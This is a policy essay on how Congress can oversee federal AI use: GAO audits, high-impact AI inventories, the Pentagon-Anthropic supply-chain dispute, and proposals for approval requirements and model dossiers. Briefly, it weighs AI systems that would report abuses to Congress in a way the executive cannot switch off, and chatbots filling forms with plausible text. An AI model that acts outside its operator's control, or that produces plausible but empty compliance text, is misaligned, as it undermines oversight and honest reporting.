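GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". Agencies also stalled under earlier presidents. In 2024 GAO complained that President Biden's Education Department regularly delayed giving it information, and members of Congress had to intervene. GAO doesn't count how many audits run into such problems, so it is unclear how much worse access has become.

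GAO had better records when it audited the National Labor Relations Board. In April 2025 one of the board's IT employees told Congress that DOGE staff had accessed its systems. GAO checked the sign-in logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July. This gave a firm answer for those dates without advanced software, but the period began two days after the employee's complaint. GAO had limited the dates to avoid overlapping with an inspector general's investigation, the Daily Herald reported. The agency had also deleted records that would have shown whether DOGE had been in sensitive systems, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), and AI models cannot search deleted records.

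GAO's access also depends on how hard its head is willing to press for it. Gene Dodaro retired as head at the end of a 15-year term, and President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the OMB official who had suggested using AI to keep agencies' documents in line with presidential intent. A Senate committee aide complained that the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process through which Congress helps choose the head of its watchdog (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). In early December, Senate Republican leaders left Ueland out of a package of nominees after Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, objected on the same grounds (Anderson 2026, *GAO Watchdog*). A head who came from OMB might get more cooperation from that office but might also be slower to fight it.

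### What the high-impact entries reveal

Agencies must report more about high-impact AI than about any other kind. For each high-impact system, the inventory should record how the agency tested it before use, what effects the agency expected, how the agency monitors it and how people can appeal. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some of this information. Brookings counted "in process" as missing, which is fair when the system is already running.

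The headline number also makes changes in labels look easier to follow than they are. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses with the higher-risk label in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it. The 32 include tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies had labeled 351 uses higher-risk in 2024, so about 144 of them have no match. Agencies may have retired or renamed many of these. Others may still be running under a lower label, in which case more than 32 lost the higher-risk label.

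PATTERN, a Justice Department tool, predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend and has played a part in decisions about early release. One office in the department lists it as high-impact, while another lists what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. The inventory gives no details of the tool's safeguards.

A committee aide could give the whole inventory to a chatbot and find such contradictions in an afternoon. The table shows how much that would help the committee.

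| Question | Reading the inventory by hand | Reading it with AI | What else the committee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which deployed high-impact uses have blank risk fields? | Yes, in a few days | Yes, in minutes | Nothing |
| Which uses lost their label? | Only where the names match | More of them, by comparing descriptions | Permanent identifiers |
| Do two offices label one tool differently? | Only if the reader notices | Probably | The agency's confirmation |
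| Did the agency test the tool properly? | No | No | The test results |
| How often do staff overrule it? | No | No | The agency's logs |
| Which uses did the agency leave out? | No | No | Access to its systems, or an insider |

AI is most useful for answering the first three questions, which help the committee decide where to look. The committee needs answers to the last three to determine whether anyone has been harmed.

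How often staff overrule a system matters because the high-impact label depends on whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. Suppose an agency's software recommends denying 2,000 disability claims and an official must sign each denial. If officials reject 600 of the recommendations, the agency can reasonably say that people make the decisions. If they reject 20, the software is making nearly all of them, regardless of what is written on the form. The agency's inventory entry could be the same in both cases.

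Blank fields are still useful to a committee, because an agency that left one blank will find it awkward to claim it has already answered the question. A committee could choose the ten most consequential incomplete entries and ask for the test reports. It should ask for the reports rather than completed entries, because an agency could have a chatbot fill every blank with plausible text overnight without making any system safer.

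### The Anthropic dispute

In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches, so the executive's purchasing can affect the tools its overseers use. A few months later the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it. The Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

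On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. GSA took Claude off USAi immediately.

Anthropic sued in two courts over designations made under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly.

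The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to pause the second designation (Washington Examiner (2026), *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*) and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

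The case also shows what a notice to Congress may leave out. The law behind the first designation required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain the risk to the relevant committees. His letters to the committees did not describe any less intrusive measures that the department had considered, and Lin found nothing about such measures in the department's record either. She also had an email that a Pentagon official sent Anthropic about a contract the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here". A committee with the best available AI could have spotted the gap in the letters, but it took a lawsuit to get the record and the email.

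There is little evidence that the dispute has restricted which AI tools Congress itself uses. The president's order applied to agencies, and the House permits Claude. The Senate left Claude off its list of 9 March, issued ten days after the order, but did not explain why in the memo. The three products on the list come from the same companies whose chatbots the Senate had allowed in 2023, long before the dispute, so the choice could equally be due to habit.

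The indirect effects are more worrying. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The large cloud companies that serve Congress also serve the Pentagon, so the ban, read literally, could have stopped them from supplying Claude to anyone. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Congress can also buy directly from vendors, but it may pay more without GSA's bargaining power.

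Companies may also become more reluctant to argue with the Pentagon. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the September ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Congress and the public learned a good deal about what the Pentagon wanted from AI because its dispute with Anthropic took place in the open. But vendors are a poor source on what happens after a sale. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and its limits on use existed only in the contract. A committee that subpoenaed the company would therefore learn what Anthropic had agreed to but very little about how the military used the model.

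### Approval before use

Currently, an agency can ignore a committee's questions about an AI system and go on using it. O'Keefe's default ban would cover the functions most open to abuse, and the executive would have to answer the committee's questions before Congress granted an exception. Besides criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, the ban might cover prosecutions and the use of troops inside the country.

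O'Keefe's example is a system that combines intelligence, mortgage applications, purchased data and footage from public security cameras to find possible crimes and decide whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably catch thousands of real offenders. But a government could also use it against opponents and spare its allies, and defendants rarely win by arguing that prosecutors singled them out.

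O'Keefe argues that general rules would not be enough, because Congress can't foresee every choice that goes into building such a system, and that judging a particular system from its test results is easier. The model for approving individual systems is Senate confirmation. If a few AI systems came to do most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who runs the department. Congress could attach an expiry date or reporting duties to its approval, and declare the approval void if the agency broke the conditions.

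O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical staff, but points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major weapons purchases. The precedent is good, but the committees that handle these purchases have had decades to build expertise, and the research office O'Keefe proposes would need years to catch up.

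A harder problem is that AI companies release better models every few months, and few bills pass that quickly. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some changes in advance, such as security fixes, but replacing the underlying model is a far bigger change. Agencies might have to choose between keeping an outdated system and waiting for another vote. That may be acceptable for a system that recommends prosecutions, but it would be a bad rule for most of government, so the list of functions has to stay short.

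O'Keefe would also exempt narrow AI, which does one limited task, because it is unlikely to replace many officials. The exemption might well cover PATTERN, even though a wrong score could keep someone in prison. Employees who knowingly broke the ban would face criminal penalties, but the prosecutors would work for the president whose administration had broken it. The penalties would probably deter vendors more, because a company also has to consider the next administration.

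### Dossiers and audits

Caputo would rely on courts to make agencies disclose information about their AI. An agency that used AI to make a rule or decide cases would have to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record. The dossier would describe the system's purpose and data, its error rates for different groups of people, attempts to make it fail, every later change and the official responsible. It would also state whether staff review the output and actually overrule it, which is what a committee most needs to know about a system labelled merely advisory. Someone who challenged the agency's decision could argue that the dossier was inadequate, so leaving a field blank would create a legal risk for the agency.

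Caputo's second proposal deals with updates, since a new model can change a policy without anyone editing a regulation. Suppose an agency's system approves 62 percent of a fixed set of test claims and its replacement approves 55 percent. If real claims follow the same pattern and the agency handles 200,000 a year, it would approve 14,000 fewer annually. Under the proposal, an agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a change significantly altered outcomes, the factors behind them or who was affected. If the change effectively amended the rule, the ordinary procedure for amending rules would apply. The agency would set the threshold for a significant change in advance, and could set it too high unless someone outside the agency checked.

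The third part is "deference to audit". Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and documented its AI to a set standard and an independent auditor had confirmed this. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. Judges would only have to check that competent people had examined the model, without having to understand it themselves.

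Caputo blames much of government's opacity on decades of accumulated paperwork, and a dossier would add to it. To limit the addition, agencies would scale the dossier to the stakes and could reuse one evaluation across many decisions. This works well for a system that processes a million similar claims, but it is less convincing for rules that staff draft with a chatbot, because the model's role differs each time.

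The choice of auditors is a more serious weakness. Caputo suggests units inside the agencies, inspectors general, GAO and perhaps a central office in OMB. Most of these are in the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues list the mass firing of inspectors general among the reasons to doubt its internal checks. GAO is independent of the president, but agencies have been refusing it records. Deference to audit would at least give them a reason to cooperate, because an agency that shut GAO out might lose an advantage in court. That incentive is the best argument for the proposal, but it would work only if judges treated unaudited systems with more suspicion.

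Caputo's scheme also depends on somebody suing, so it would seldom reach military or intelligence systems. O'Keefe's would cover some of those systems if they operated inside the country. The two proposals fit together fairly well, with O'Keefe's requiring approval for a few dangerous functions and Caputo's requiring dossiers for the benefits and licensing systems that affect far more people.

### Systems that nobody declares

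Neither proposal would reveal a system that the executive kept secret. Exposing one usually takes an insider, like the IT employee at the labour board. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect workers who report serious AI dangers even if nobody has broken a law. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to rule on a retaliation complaint, the worker could go to federal court, so a hostile administration could not block the case by doing nothing.

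O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could itself give Congress some of this information, for example by complying automatically with subpoenas or reporting certain abuses to committees. Such a system would do more to solve Congress's access problem than any analytical tool, provided that the executive couldn't switch the reporting off. It would also give committees a permanent connection to sensitive files, which is a security risk because some committees have recently had trouble keeping intruders out of their own files.

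Congress has a simpler option that needs no new technology. After a grace period, spending bills could deny money to any high-impact system already running without the safeguards OMB requires. Vetoing a spending bill risks a government shutdown, so this condition would be more likely to survive than a separate AI law. Based on the 2025 figures, most agencies with deployed high-impact systems would have urgent work to do to comply.
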